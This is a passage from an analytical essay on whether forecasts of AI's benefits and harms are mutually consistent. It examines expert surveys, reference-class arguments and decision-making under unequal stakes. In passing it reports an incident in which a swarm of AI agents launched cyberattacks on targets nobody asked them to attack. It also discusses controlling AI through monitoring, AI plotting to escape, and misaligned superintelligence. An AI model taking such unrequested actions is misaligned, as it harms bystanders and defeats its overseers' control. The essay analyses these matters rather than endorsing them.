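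That result is a bit odd. It leaves about 5 percent for catastrophes without AI in both scenarios, yet the same experts expect rapid progress to cut deaths from three infectious diseases by about 80 percent. Medicine that powerful should also make a natural pandemic less deadly. Perhaps the experts think AI would cancel out this gain by making wars more likely. Or perhaps they didn't think about medicine in Wave 9, because nobody asked them about it until Wave 10.

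### The flaw in the first wave

The next check is whether the conditional forecasts fit the unconditional ones, which requires a probability for each scenario. LEAP's first wave did not provide these. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so the answers are forecasts of vote shares. The institute originally reported them as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario.

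Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, first noticed the mistake, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through its consequences. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. She expects 80 percent of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 percent to choose it even if it doesn't. Her average forecast for the vote share is

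0.23 × 80 + 0.77 × 20 = 34 percent

The same arithmetic works backwards. If she had answered 23 percent, she would be giving rapid progress only a 5 percent chance.

Her best answer also depends on the scoring rule. She should answer 34 percent if the organisers penalise the squared error, but 20 percent if they penalise the absolute error, because that is the vote share she thinks most likely. LEAP used squared errors, but few people would work out the best answer under that rule in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it. As titotal points out, we can't know which question people thought they were answering.

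The institute corrected the three passages that mentioned the result. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question itself because a vote can be scored in 2030, while people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. It also argued that the error did not affect the report's main findings. Both points are reasonable, but a vote share can't replace a probability. titotal suggests asking for the plain probability first and adding questions that can be scored.

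The flaw should not affect the conditional forecasts in Waves 9 and 10, because panelists were told to assume a scenario. In Wave 8, panelists were asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. That is a real probability, although it depends on how the panel would vote. Using the first wave's vote shares to weight the later forecasts would reintroduce the flaw.

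### One set of weights

A separate survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), provides better weights for the scenarios. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The average economist gave a 14 percent chance that 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 47 percent chance that it would match the moderate one, leaving 39 percent for slow progress.

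The unconditional risk should equal the weighted average of the risks in the three scenarios:

P(H) = 0.39 × P(H given slow) + 0.47 × P(H given moderate) + 0.14 × P(H given rapid)

The institute's written highlights of Wave 9 don't include the moderate scenario, but we can work out what its risk would have to be. For 2050, the equation is 2 = 0.39 × 1 + 0.47 × m + 0.14 × 5, so m is about 1.9 percent. The table also shows the result of treating the first wave's vote shares as probabilities, with 28 percent for slow, 23 percent for rapid and the remaining 49 percent for moderate.

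| Risk of AI catastrophe in the moderate scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed with the economists' weights | 0.27% | 1.9% | 6.0% |
| Needed with the first wave's vote shares | 0.10% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Plausible range, from slow to rapid | 0.08 to 1% | 1 to 5% | 2 to 10% |

Every required value falls between the slow and rapid forecasts, so the experts' medians pass the test, though they could have failed it. If moderate progress is at least as risky as slow progress, the 2030 figures imply that the rapid scenario can be at most 24 percent likely. An expert who accepts the two conditional forecasts but thinks rapid progress is 40 percent likely would need to forecast an overall risk of at least 0.45 percent by 2030, instead of 0.3 percent.

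Even 14 percent may be too high for the rapid scenario. AI that matches the best humans at nearly everything would also meet LEAP's definition of artificial general intelligence, which requires it to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The rapid scenario therefore can't be more likely than artificial general intelligence by the same date. The Wave 8 medians imply only about a 20 percent chance that most panellists will recognise artificial general intelligence by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), and presumably much less by 2030.

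This isn't necessarily a contradiction. The economists judged which scenario would be the closest match, and a world well short of the rapid scenario could still be closer to it than to the moderate one. The panel might also be slow to agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The catastrophe forecasts still pass the check with a weight of only 5 percent on rapid progress and 39 percent on slow.

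The same weights have to apply to the benefits. If the moderate scenario's forecasts fall between those of the other two, then with the economists' weights the overall forecast should be roughly between 0.95 and 1.5 million for deaths from the three diseases in 2050, and roughly between 86 and 91 years for life expectancy in 2100. The highlights of Wave 10 don't give unconditional forecasts for either, so this check isn't possible with them.

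Events since the surveys suggest shifting the weights towards faster progress. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The first report also gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. By Todd's account, AI seems to have done so already.

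Suppose a forecaster moves 20 percentage points of weight from slow to rapid progress. Her estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rises by 0.8 percentage points by 2050 and 1.6 by 2100. She should also expect about 230,000 fewer deaths from the three diseases in 2050 and two more years of life expectancy in 2100. If she updates only the harms or only the benefits, she is using different weights for each.

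### What group medians can't show

Passing these tests doesn't show that any panellist was consistent, and failing them wouldn't show that anyone was inconsistent. Suppose three people each think slow and rapid progress are equally likely, and give these probabilities for a catastrophe.

| | If slow | If rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Ben | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Chloe | 0% | 2% | 1% |
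| Median | 0% | 4% | 4% |

Each person's overall forecast is the average of their two conditional forecasts. But the median conditional forecasts average 2 percent, while the median overall forecast is 4 percent. Someone who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the panel's forecasts were inconsistent. The medians can also be consistent when individual forecasts aren't, because several people's mistakes can cancel out.

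The equation applies to probabilities and averages but not to median forecasts of quantities such as deaths, so the ranges for benefits are rougher than the test for catastrophe. A proper check would require each person's answers to both waves. The institute has some of the data it needs, since it calculated AI's share of catastrophic risk separately for each respondent.

Medians also don't show how the benefits and harms are related. A median forecast of 95 years for life expectancy is compatible with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, because a small chance of disaster barely changes a median. But 95 isn't the average over all the ways that rapid progress could turn out. The published questions don't cover the four combinations of benefit and harm, so the fourth check isn't possible.

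### The precedents behind the answers

The published summaries of forecasters' reasons name more precedents for benefits than for harms. In Wave 10, some forecasters based their life expectancy forecasts on places where people already live longer than in the United States, such as Monaco and San Marino. Others expected life satisfaction to stay flat because neither the 2008 financial crisis nor COVID-19 had moved it much.

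In Wave 9, most of the reported reasons were about mechanisms. Forecasters thought that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, that AI would help attackers more than defenders, and that governments would gain better tools for surveillance and repression. These are claims about AI, and the highlights mention no past cases showing how often such mechanisms lead to disaster, so the swap check works in only one direction.

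If a global financial crisis and a pandemic barely changed how people rate their satisfaction with life, then those ratings may hardly respond to large losses either. A forecaster who uses this record to doubt that AI will raise life satisfaction should also doubt that AI will lower it. The panel's flat forecast may therefore reflect the measure more than the effects of AI. Some panellists expected a "crisis in human purpose", but they would need a different precedent to support that forecast.

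Forecasters could have cited a precedent for the harm forecasts. Steinhardt's count of catastrophes since 1500 implies about a 0.2 percent chance each year of an event that kills 10 percent of humanity, or about 5 percent by 2050 and 14 percent by 2100. Without assuming a scenario, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. These totals are close to Steinhardt's, but about half of the risk in the experts' medians comes from AI, while every event on Steinhardt's list was an epidemic, war or famine. So the experts must think the old causes have become much less dangerous, which is plausible for famine and disease but harder to defend for war.

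An obstacle to AI's harms can also affect its benefits, and vice versa. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. A forecaster who lowers her estimate of the chance of catastrophe because of such restrictions should ask whether they would also delay new medicines.

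Experts and superforecasters give a major AI disaster about twice the probability that the public does. Yet in Wave 8, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. These answers are consistent if experts expect both larger benefits and larger harms from AI than the public does. In the same wave, experts did give higher probabilities than the public to AI's impact matching that of electricity or agriculture.

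### Economists on growth and work

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* provides a better pair of forecasts in one respect, because the same economists forecast both growth and employment in a single survey. The institute's summary concentrates on the economists' answers but gives all four groups' views on the pace of progress. Economists gave a combined probability of 61 percent to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, AI experts 62 percent, superforecasters 55 percent and the public 59 percent.

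Even the moderate scenario assumes a big advance, with AI completing coding tasks that take a person five days and running research laboratories with some human help. In the rapid scenario, AI also runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive. The median economist nevertheless expects fairly ordinary growth.

| US forecast for 2050 | No scenario | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.5% | 3.5% |
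| Share of adults working or looking for work | about 58% | 55% |

That share, called the labour force participation rate, was 62.6 percent in 2025. In the rapid scenario, economists attribute about half of its fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expect the richest tenth of Americans to own 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050 in that scenario, a share last seen in 1939.

The economists give rapid progress a 14 percent chance. With that weight, growth in the other scenarios must average about 2.3 percent to give 2.5 percent overall, and participation must average about 58.5 percent to give 58 percent. Both averages are plausible, so the medians pass this check, subject to the same warning as before. The medians also suggest that economists expect most of the fall in participation even if progress isn't rapid. The Congressional Budget Office expects hardly any fall, with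 participation still at 62.2 percent in 2050.

Some economists expected growth to rise slowly because electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to improve productivity after they came into wide use. But in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects participation to drop 3.5 points in about five years, to 59.1 percent by 2030, and then only 4.1 points over the next twenty. If businesses need decades to make good use of AI, it is odd that almost half of the fall would come in the first five years.

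One possible explanation is that companies will stop hiring because they expect AI to replace workers, before they have reorganised enough to produce more. An ageing population also accounts for some of the fall. The economists who mentioned electrification may not be the ones who expect people to leave work quickly, but we can't tell from the medians. Anyone who holds both views needs one of these explanations, because otherwise they are applying the delay to the benefit and not to the harm.

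If AI progresses rapidly, LEAP's experts expect growth of 5 percent a year in 2050 across the advanced economies, while these economists expect 3.5 percent in the US. The surveys differ in the places they cover and the people they polled, but forecasters in both had to assume that AI had become extremely capable by 2030, so doubts about whether that will happen can't explain the gap.

The economic study found the same pattern among its own forecasters, who disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how fast it would arrive. For example, suppose two economists agree that growth will be 4 percent with rapid progress and 2 percent without it, but one gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other gives it 20. Their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 2.4 percent. Suppose two others agree that rapid progress has a 15 percent chance, but one thinks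 it would leave growth at 2 percent and the other thinks it would raise growth to 8. Their forecasts are 2.0 and 2.9 percent, a gap more than four times as large.

The sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 project on AI risk were divided in the same way. In both studies, the choice of precedents matters most for forecasting what happens after AI becomes capable.

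## Checking well-known arguments about transformative AI

Most public arguments about AI's future contain no probabilities, so readers can't check the arithmetic. They can still check which reference classes a writer uses for benefits and for harms, whether both forecasts assume equally capable AI, and whether any change of class reflects a real difference in how the benefits and harms would come about.

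### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because a new capability changes little until companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed."

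They use the same reference class for AI's harms, which they expect to resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that they also count bubbles and powerful monopolies as normal. They therefore pass the swap check easily for outcomes that need wide adoption, such as faster growth and mass unemployment.

Some harms don't need wide adoption. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, makes this objection in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and it worries mainly about AI companies, governments and armed forces. Suppose 100 organisations each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of giving an AI system unsupervised control of something dangerous. After five years, only about ten will have done it, but the chance that at least one has is above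 99.9 percent. One reckless user may be enough to cause a disaster, whereas a benefit such as cheaper medical care depends on how many hospitals adopt AI.

The two sides also measure adoption differently. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 percent of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A forecaster could easily use the low figure to argue that cures will come slowly and the high one to argue that accidents will come soon. She should choose one definition of adoption and use it for both forecasts.

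Narayanan and Kapoor make separate arguments for slow adoption and against catastrophe. On catastrophe, they argue that people can keep AI systems under control, for example by auditing and monitoring them, even if nobody can guarantee that the systems have the right goals. They point out that a reader can accept either argument without the other. Evidence that companies will take decades to reorganise around AI therefore doesn't show that AI is safe. The AI Futures Project thinks such controls will work on AI of roughly human ability but not on much more capable systems. It compares them to ordinary web security, which stops petty criminals but not a national intelligence service.

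Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in a class with electricity, but they have also written, in an argument about policy, that AI risk has "no useful reference class". The two claims are consistent if the history of electricity shows how technologies spread and a catastrophe would come about in some other way. In that case, electricity's record is not evidence that AI will avoid catastrophe, and the case for safety depends entirely on the argument about control.

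In a footnote, they state one exception to their capability assumption, admitting that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Narayanan (2026) repeats in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless a break of this kind occurs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that self-improvement has begun. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Both claims could be right, because AI can speed up well-defined research tasks without being able to run an open-ended project. If self-improvement does remove the delay, it will do so for every benefit and harm held up by AI's limits, but not for those held up by the law.

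The most interesting reply, *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, accepts normal technology as the reference class. It infers from the early harms of farming and industry that a normal technology's harms may come before its benefits. Its author thinks that technologies which change production or coordination tend to help powerful people first. He or she gives two-to-one odds that, if people have superintelligence and a reasonably good future in 2040, they will widely agree that AI did more harm than good for a while.

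The essay estimates that the bad period lasted about 10,000 years for farming and about 100 years for industry, and suggests that AI's bad period will be shorter and perhaps much more intense. Two cases can't establish a trend, and the author concedes that the sample is tiny. It would also be strange to expect a short, intense bad period from normal technology, since a technology that takes decades to spread should take decades to do most of its damage.

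A weaker version of the reply is hard to answer. As the hand-loom weavers' case suggests, anyone who expects AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution should expect serious losses for some workers before the wider gains arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because they never promised early gains. This is a bigger problem for people who cite their essay as a reason to relax. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain why some readers accept the essay, but it isn't evidence against the argument.

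### "Technology has always turned out well"

Optimists often answer worries about AI by pointing to the record of technology as a whole. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, writes that long-term progress in science, technology and values has tended to make lives "longer, freer, and more prosperous". But he also argues that the verdict on technology depends on whether it brings about the end of humanity. The popular argument leaves out that qualification and treats the record as a forecast that AI will bring huge benefits and no catastrophe.

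Critics object that "technology" is too varied to be a reference class. Glucose monitors keep people with diabetes alive, computer viruses are made to do damage, and hair clips do little good or harm. All of them apply knowledge to some purpose, but we can infer almost nothing from that about whether the next technology will be good.

People who make the argument also tend to forget weapons. Nuclear and chemical weapons are technologies, and governments have banned or restricted them because of the harm they do. Someone who leaves them out because they are harmful has defined the reference class by its outcomes.

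A defender can reply that a broad class is a sensible place to start when nobody has seen the thing being forecast. Similarly, "lying is wrong" is a useful rule even though some lies are kind, because it makes people look for a good reason before they lie. Many people also distrust whatever is new while happily using what was new ten years ago, and the long record helps correct that bias.

The many past technologies that proved beneficial are a fair starting point for a forecast, but their number doesn't help if AI belongs in a different reference class. Before 1492, people in the Americas could have observed that new ways of weaving baskets had always served them well, but this would have been a poor basis for forecasting what would happen when Europeans arrived. The analogy can't settle the question, because the two sides disagree about whether AI will behave more like the newcomers than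 like the baskets. But it shows why the optimist has to argue that AI is a typical technology before she can use the record.

The swap check reveals a further problem, even for someone who accepts the class and includes the weapons. Technologies rarely cause catastrophes partly because most of them can't do anything on that scale. They rarely transform the world for the same reason. In Freitas-Groff's figures, only 1.25 percent of historic inventions did so. A forecaster who uses all technology as the class for both questions should therefore expect AI's benefits and harms to be small. An optimist who expects AI to be as transformative as electricity but as safe as a typical technology is using a different class for each question.

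She could repair the argument by using only general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, for both forecasts. The case for large benefits would then be reasonable. But there are few such technologies, and as the invented example with ten of them showed, we can learn very little about how likely a catastrophe is from a few cases without one.

She could also make the weaker claim that technology usually turns out well, which the record supports much better than the claim that it always does. Someone who gives AI a 90 percent chance of going very well and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe can accept this weaker claim.

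### Rapid cures and serious risks

Leaders of AI companies often promise that AI will deliver cures and economic growth faster than any earlier technology did. Dario Amodei is a good test case because he has written at length about both benefits and risks. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), he predicts that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

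Amodei's essay on risks, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), begins by repeating the definition of powerful AI from his essay on benefits. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at about 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought such a system might be one or two years away but could take much longer.

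He therefore passes the capability check by using the same definition for benefits and harms. His evidence that such AI is coming also applies equally to both, because it is a trend in AI itself. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he writes that if the past decade's progress continues, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years.

The two essays do differ in what they assume about safety. Amodei says the essay on benefits describes a civilisation that has already dealt with the risks. In the earlier notation, it concerns P(B given C and no H), which is higher than P(B given C) if a catastrophe would prevent the cures. Suppose the chance of rapid cures is 80 percent if powerful AI arrives without a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent. The chance of rapid cures once powerful AI arrives is then 0.8 × 80 percent,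 or 64 percent. People who quote his prediction of cures without the condition make him sound more optimistic than he is.

His later writing is harder to check because the harm he describes could come years before the benefit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He also describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

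We can partly fill in the missing dates from his other statements. Over the longer period, he expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI gets more powerful without better safeguards. For the shorter period, Lockwood's *From Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one. A thousand years of progress in ten years averages 100 per year, so he must expect progress to start slowly. That makes sense if scientists first have to build equipment, run experiments and begin trials.

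This is the right kind of causal difference, because a program can attack computers as soon as it is able to, while a new drug needs months or years of work in the physical world. A swarm may also need less ability than Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires, which would be another reason for the attack to come first. But the difference in physical work applies more to cyberattacks than to biological attacks, because designing a new pathogen also takes laboratory work.

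His view of self-improvement needs the same defence. In 2024, he thought that AI would probably help build better AI, but that limits other than intelligence would make the effect smaller than people might imagine. In September 2026, he wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was getting better at building its successors, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to control it. He seems to play down self-improvement when forecasting benefits and emphasise it when forecasting harms.

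The dates suggest the same thing. In his most optimistic case in 2024, powerful AI would arrive by late 2026, and 5 to 10 years of rapid biology would then bring the cures between about 2031 and 2036. His newer forecast gives the same years, so the recent acceleration has not moved the cures any earlier than that. This is consistent if experiments and trials limit the pace of medicine, since smarter AI would then speed up attacks on software much more than cures. If they don't, he should expect the cures sooner too.

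Amodei is less careful when he names precedents. He hopes that AI will be the latest in a "long line of technological miracles", a class that excludes failed and harmful technologies by definition. He adds that many earlier technologies also brought risks, but he doesn't say how often they turned out badly. His forecasts don't depend on this class, because he mostly argues from what powerful AI could do.

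Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. That is a good reason to forecast each policy separately, but not to avoid forecasting. The benefits depend on those choices too, so each policy needs a forecast of both its benefits and its harms. For example, he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. The same delay might postpone cures by up to a year or two, or by less if clinical trials are the main obstacle.

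Kapoor and colleagues reply that many AI chief executives assume superintelligence will remove every organisational and legal obstacle. The criticism is fair when someone promises cures without mentioning clinical trials. It is less fair to Amodei, who doubts that a century of progress can fit into a year.

A better reply is that one wrong assumption about capabilities can make both forecasts wrong, as noted earlier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly derives both new weapons of mass destruction and dramatic improvements in people's lives from the idea that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. The head of an AI company may also have a motive to overstate how powerful AI will be, and the capability check can't detect that.

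### Superhuman AI as a special case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people would not survive superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods. In an online supplement, *Are you just pessimistic?*, they describe themselves as much more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and new drugs, and somewhat less worried about nuclear war. But they call smarter-than-human AI "a special case", because other technologies don't think for themselves, plot to escape or build still more powerful technology.

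If superhuman AI belongs to no class of technologies, Yudkowsky and Soares can't use such a class to forecast its benefits either, and they mostly don't. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they say that superhuman AI could help to cure cancer, heart disease and the diseases of ageing far faster than people could alone. They base this on what such a system would be able to do, which is also why they fear it. They think people would get these benefits only if the AI were aligned, meaning that it steered towards what people want. They expect "nothing, and worse than nothing" if developers rush.

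They do rely on medicine's ordinary record once, when they expect gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI tools to keep producing treatments without superintelligence. This is consistent with treating superhuman AI as an exception, because those are ordinary technologies.

An example with invented numbers shows how the forecasts fit together. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that someone builds superhuman AI with current methods, a 95 percent chance that it then kills everyone, and a 95 percent chance of enormous benefits if it doesn't. The probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. The probability of the benefits is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 4 percent. The benefits are unlikely only because the catastrophe would prevent them.

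Without a reference class, nobody can run the swap check on this pair, so readers have to examine the argument directly. Yudkowsky and Soares ask them to imagine a prediction that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. Anyone could invent hundreds of stories that end this way, but the outcome is too specific to happen unless something powerful is aiming for it. They think a good future with superhuman AI is similarly specific, because an AI could pursue many different goals, most of which don't require people, and current methods give developers very little control over which one it gets.

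A weakness of this argument is that developers aim for a good outcome. Very few of the paths a plane could take after take-off end safely on a runway, yet almost every flight lands safely. The share of possible outcomes that are good is a poor guide to how likely they are when skilled people are working towards them. That share also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, as in the cube factory example.

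Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that engineers understand how to steer planes, but nobody yet knows how to steer the goals of a superhuman AI. That is the real disagreement, and people can look for evidence about it, for example by testing whether training still produces the intended goals as systems get more capable. Success with weaker systems might not carry over to much stronger ones, though.

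Sceptics also complain that "AI is different" can be used to dismiss any evidence. If someone points out that people control today's AI, the reply is that future AI will be smarter. If someone points out that a shortage of computer chips limits AI's progress, the reply is that a smart enough system will find a way around it. If a claim is compatible with every observation, forecasters have nothing to update on, so it is reasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares what evidence would lower their estimate.

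But this complaint applies just as much to the benefits. People who hope that aligned superintelligence would quickly cure ageing are also assuming that a system nobody has seen could overcome obstacles that have stopped everyone else. A sceptic who rejects such reasoning about catastrophe should also reject it about cures.

Someone who finds "special case" too convenient could return to the class of more capable species, as *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* suggests. Actual cases would then support some of the pessimism. But people design and train AI systems, whereas the animals that died out had no influence over what humans were like. The class also gives a much lower risk than the book does, unless a forecaster relies on the worst extinctions in the class.

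### Slow medicine and dangerous machines

*Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a superintelligence would need a long time to cure ageing, for two reasons. First, AI learned to write and draw from billions of examples, but no comparable collection of data exists for human bodies. The author guesses that researchers have perhaps 0.01 percent of the data they would need. Second, feedback is slow, because it may take decades to find out whether a drug extends life without causing other problems, whereas a person can judge a picture in seconds. The author says there is "no way to rush" trials, however clever the AI is.

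The author bases the forecast of slow benefits on the reference class of biomedical research, including what the post calls decades of failure in longevity research. The post gives no reference class for harms, but mentions in brackets that superintelligence has "many grievous risks and downsides". At first sight, this looks like the second forecaster's mistake, since the AI seems weak at medicine but strong at causing damage.

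Whether the contrast is justified depends on which risk the author means. A system that attacks computers has plenty of code to learn from and can see within seconds whether an attack worked. A system that manipulates people has huge amounts of text to learn from and can see people's reactions quickly. Neither has to wait for human bodies to age, so a superintelligence could be dangerous in these ways long before it cured anything.

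The contrast is weaker for engineered diseases, because someone designing a new pathogen would face a similar shortage of data. An attacker could still skip some of the work, such as testing for side effects and getting consent.

The author identifies a step that slows down cures but doesn't say which of the grievous risks avoid that step, and could easily complete the argument by naming them. In a reply to a comment, the author warns that letting a superintelligence gather biomedical data however it liked would lead to a "body horror dystopia". This suggests another causal link, because the quickest route to the cures might cause some of the harm.

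The argument about benefits has a stranger inconsistency. The author estimates that redirecting the money now going into superintelligence to longevity research would increase that field's funding at least a hundredfold and probably solve the problem much faster. But if nobody can rush trials, extra money can't rush them either. It could pay for more data and many simultaneous trials, but a superintelligence might help with both too.

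Commenters gave several reasons to expect faster cures. An AI could run huge numbers of experiments on tissue in parallel. It could study zebrafish that develop cancer in two to four weeks, or test treatments on some of the more than 20,000 bodies donated to science each year. The author called these ideas wildly speculative. The commenter who suggested most of them also thinks people should stop before building superintelligence because it would be dangerous, so at least that commenter is as confident in its ability to do harm as in its ability to do good.

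The AI Futures Project's more general answer to the data problem is that future AI may learn from far fewer examples. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. Faster learning would help with only part of the problem. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, Cotra distinguishes the wait for real-world data from people's reluctance to be guinea pigs for a system that still has bugs. An AI that learns quickly would need less data, but someone would still have to take a drug for ten years to reveal its ten-year effects.

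Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck but think the analysis should go on to ask whether regulators could change how they work and whether computer simulations could replace some tests. If so, the delay in the benefits is partly a choice, and a forecaster who relies on that delay has to predict what governments will do. She should make the same effort for harms by asking how quickly governments and companies could improve their defences.

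### The verdicts

These verdicts are about whether each argument's forecasts of benefits and harms fit together, not about whether the forecasts are true.

| Argument | Basis for benefits | Basis for harms | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology | Slow spread of electricity and the internet | The same, plus a separate argument that people can control AI | Consistent for harms that need wide adoption; consistent given a stated reason for catastrophe |
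| Technology has always turned out well | The most successful technologies | All technologies, usually without weapons | Inconsistent as stated |
| Powerful AI will bring rapid cures and serious risks | What powerful AI could do | The same, plus recent incidents | Consistent given a stated reason: cures need experiments and trials, and cyberattacks don't |
| Superhuman AI is a special case | What an aligned superintelligence could do | What a misaligned one could do | Consistent |
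| Superintelligence won't cure disease quickly | Slow biomedical research | None named | Consistent given a stated reason: some attacks don't need the missing data or long trials, but the author has to say which risks these are |

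## Where unequal stakes belong in a decision

It is reasonable to think that a catastrophe would be far worse than a missed benefit. Some people use this to defend an alarming reference class for AI's harms without naming any causal difference, arguing that it is safer to overestimate the harm than to underestimate it. This counts the severity of the harm twice, once in the forecast and again when weighing the possible outcomes.

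A decision depends on how likely each outcome is and how much it matters. The standard way to combine the two is to multiply each outcome's probability by its value and add the results, which gives the expected value of acting. Suppose two ministers, Maria and Tom, must decide whether to let a company release a powerful AI system. They agree that releasing it has a 40 percent chance of bringing a large benefit and a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Both value the benefit at 10 and refusing the release at zero. Maria values the catastrophe at −100, and Tom values it at −300.

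Maria: 0.4 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = +2

Tom: 0.4 × 10 − 0.02 × 300 = −2

Maria approves the release and Tom refuses it, although they agree about every probability.

Suppose an adviser who dreads the catastrophe picks a scarier reference class and reports a risk of 6 percent. Maria's total falls to −2, so she refuses a release that her own values favour. Tom's falls to −14, because the severity is counted twice, first in the adviser's probability and again in the value Tom assigns to the catastrophe. The distortion grows if several people do this. If a forecaster, an adviser and an official each double the risk to be safe, a 2 percent risk becomes 16 percent.

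People who buy fire insurance manage to keep the stakes separate from the probability. A homeowner can insure her house because a fire would ruin her and still believe that a fire is very unlikely. Choosing a hopeful reference class for AI because cures would matter so much is as wrong as choosing a pessimistic one because the harms would be severe, though both can seem like common sense.

Uncertainty about a risk can still legitimately raise the estimate. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent should use the average, about 5 percent. That average comes from her uncertainty about the risk, so it would be the same if the outcome were good.

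### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", think governments shouldn't use probabilities of existential catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a probability to a sceptic and reject all three.

One way to estimate a risk is to look at similar past cases. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough for insurance. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

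Another approach is to use a model, as scientists do for asteroids. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and calculate how much dust would darken the sky long enough to destroy farming. AI risk depends on future technology and politics, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

That leaves personal judgment backed by a track record. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it near zero. Past scores can't show whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ only once in 100 forecasts, and then their scores are almost the same. Reliably identifying the better forecaster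 would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore put a one-in-a-million risk at 1 percent, ten thousand times too high, without anyone noticing.

Most of this also applies to forecasts of very large benefits. No past technology has cured most diseases within ten years, so a forecast that AI will do so has no close reference class either. Economists have models of growth, while no one has comparable models of losing control over AI. But the growth models need an estimate of how much research AI can do by itself, which is one of the main things in dispute.

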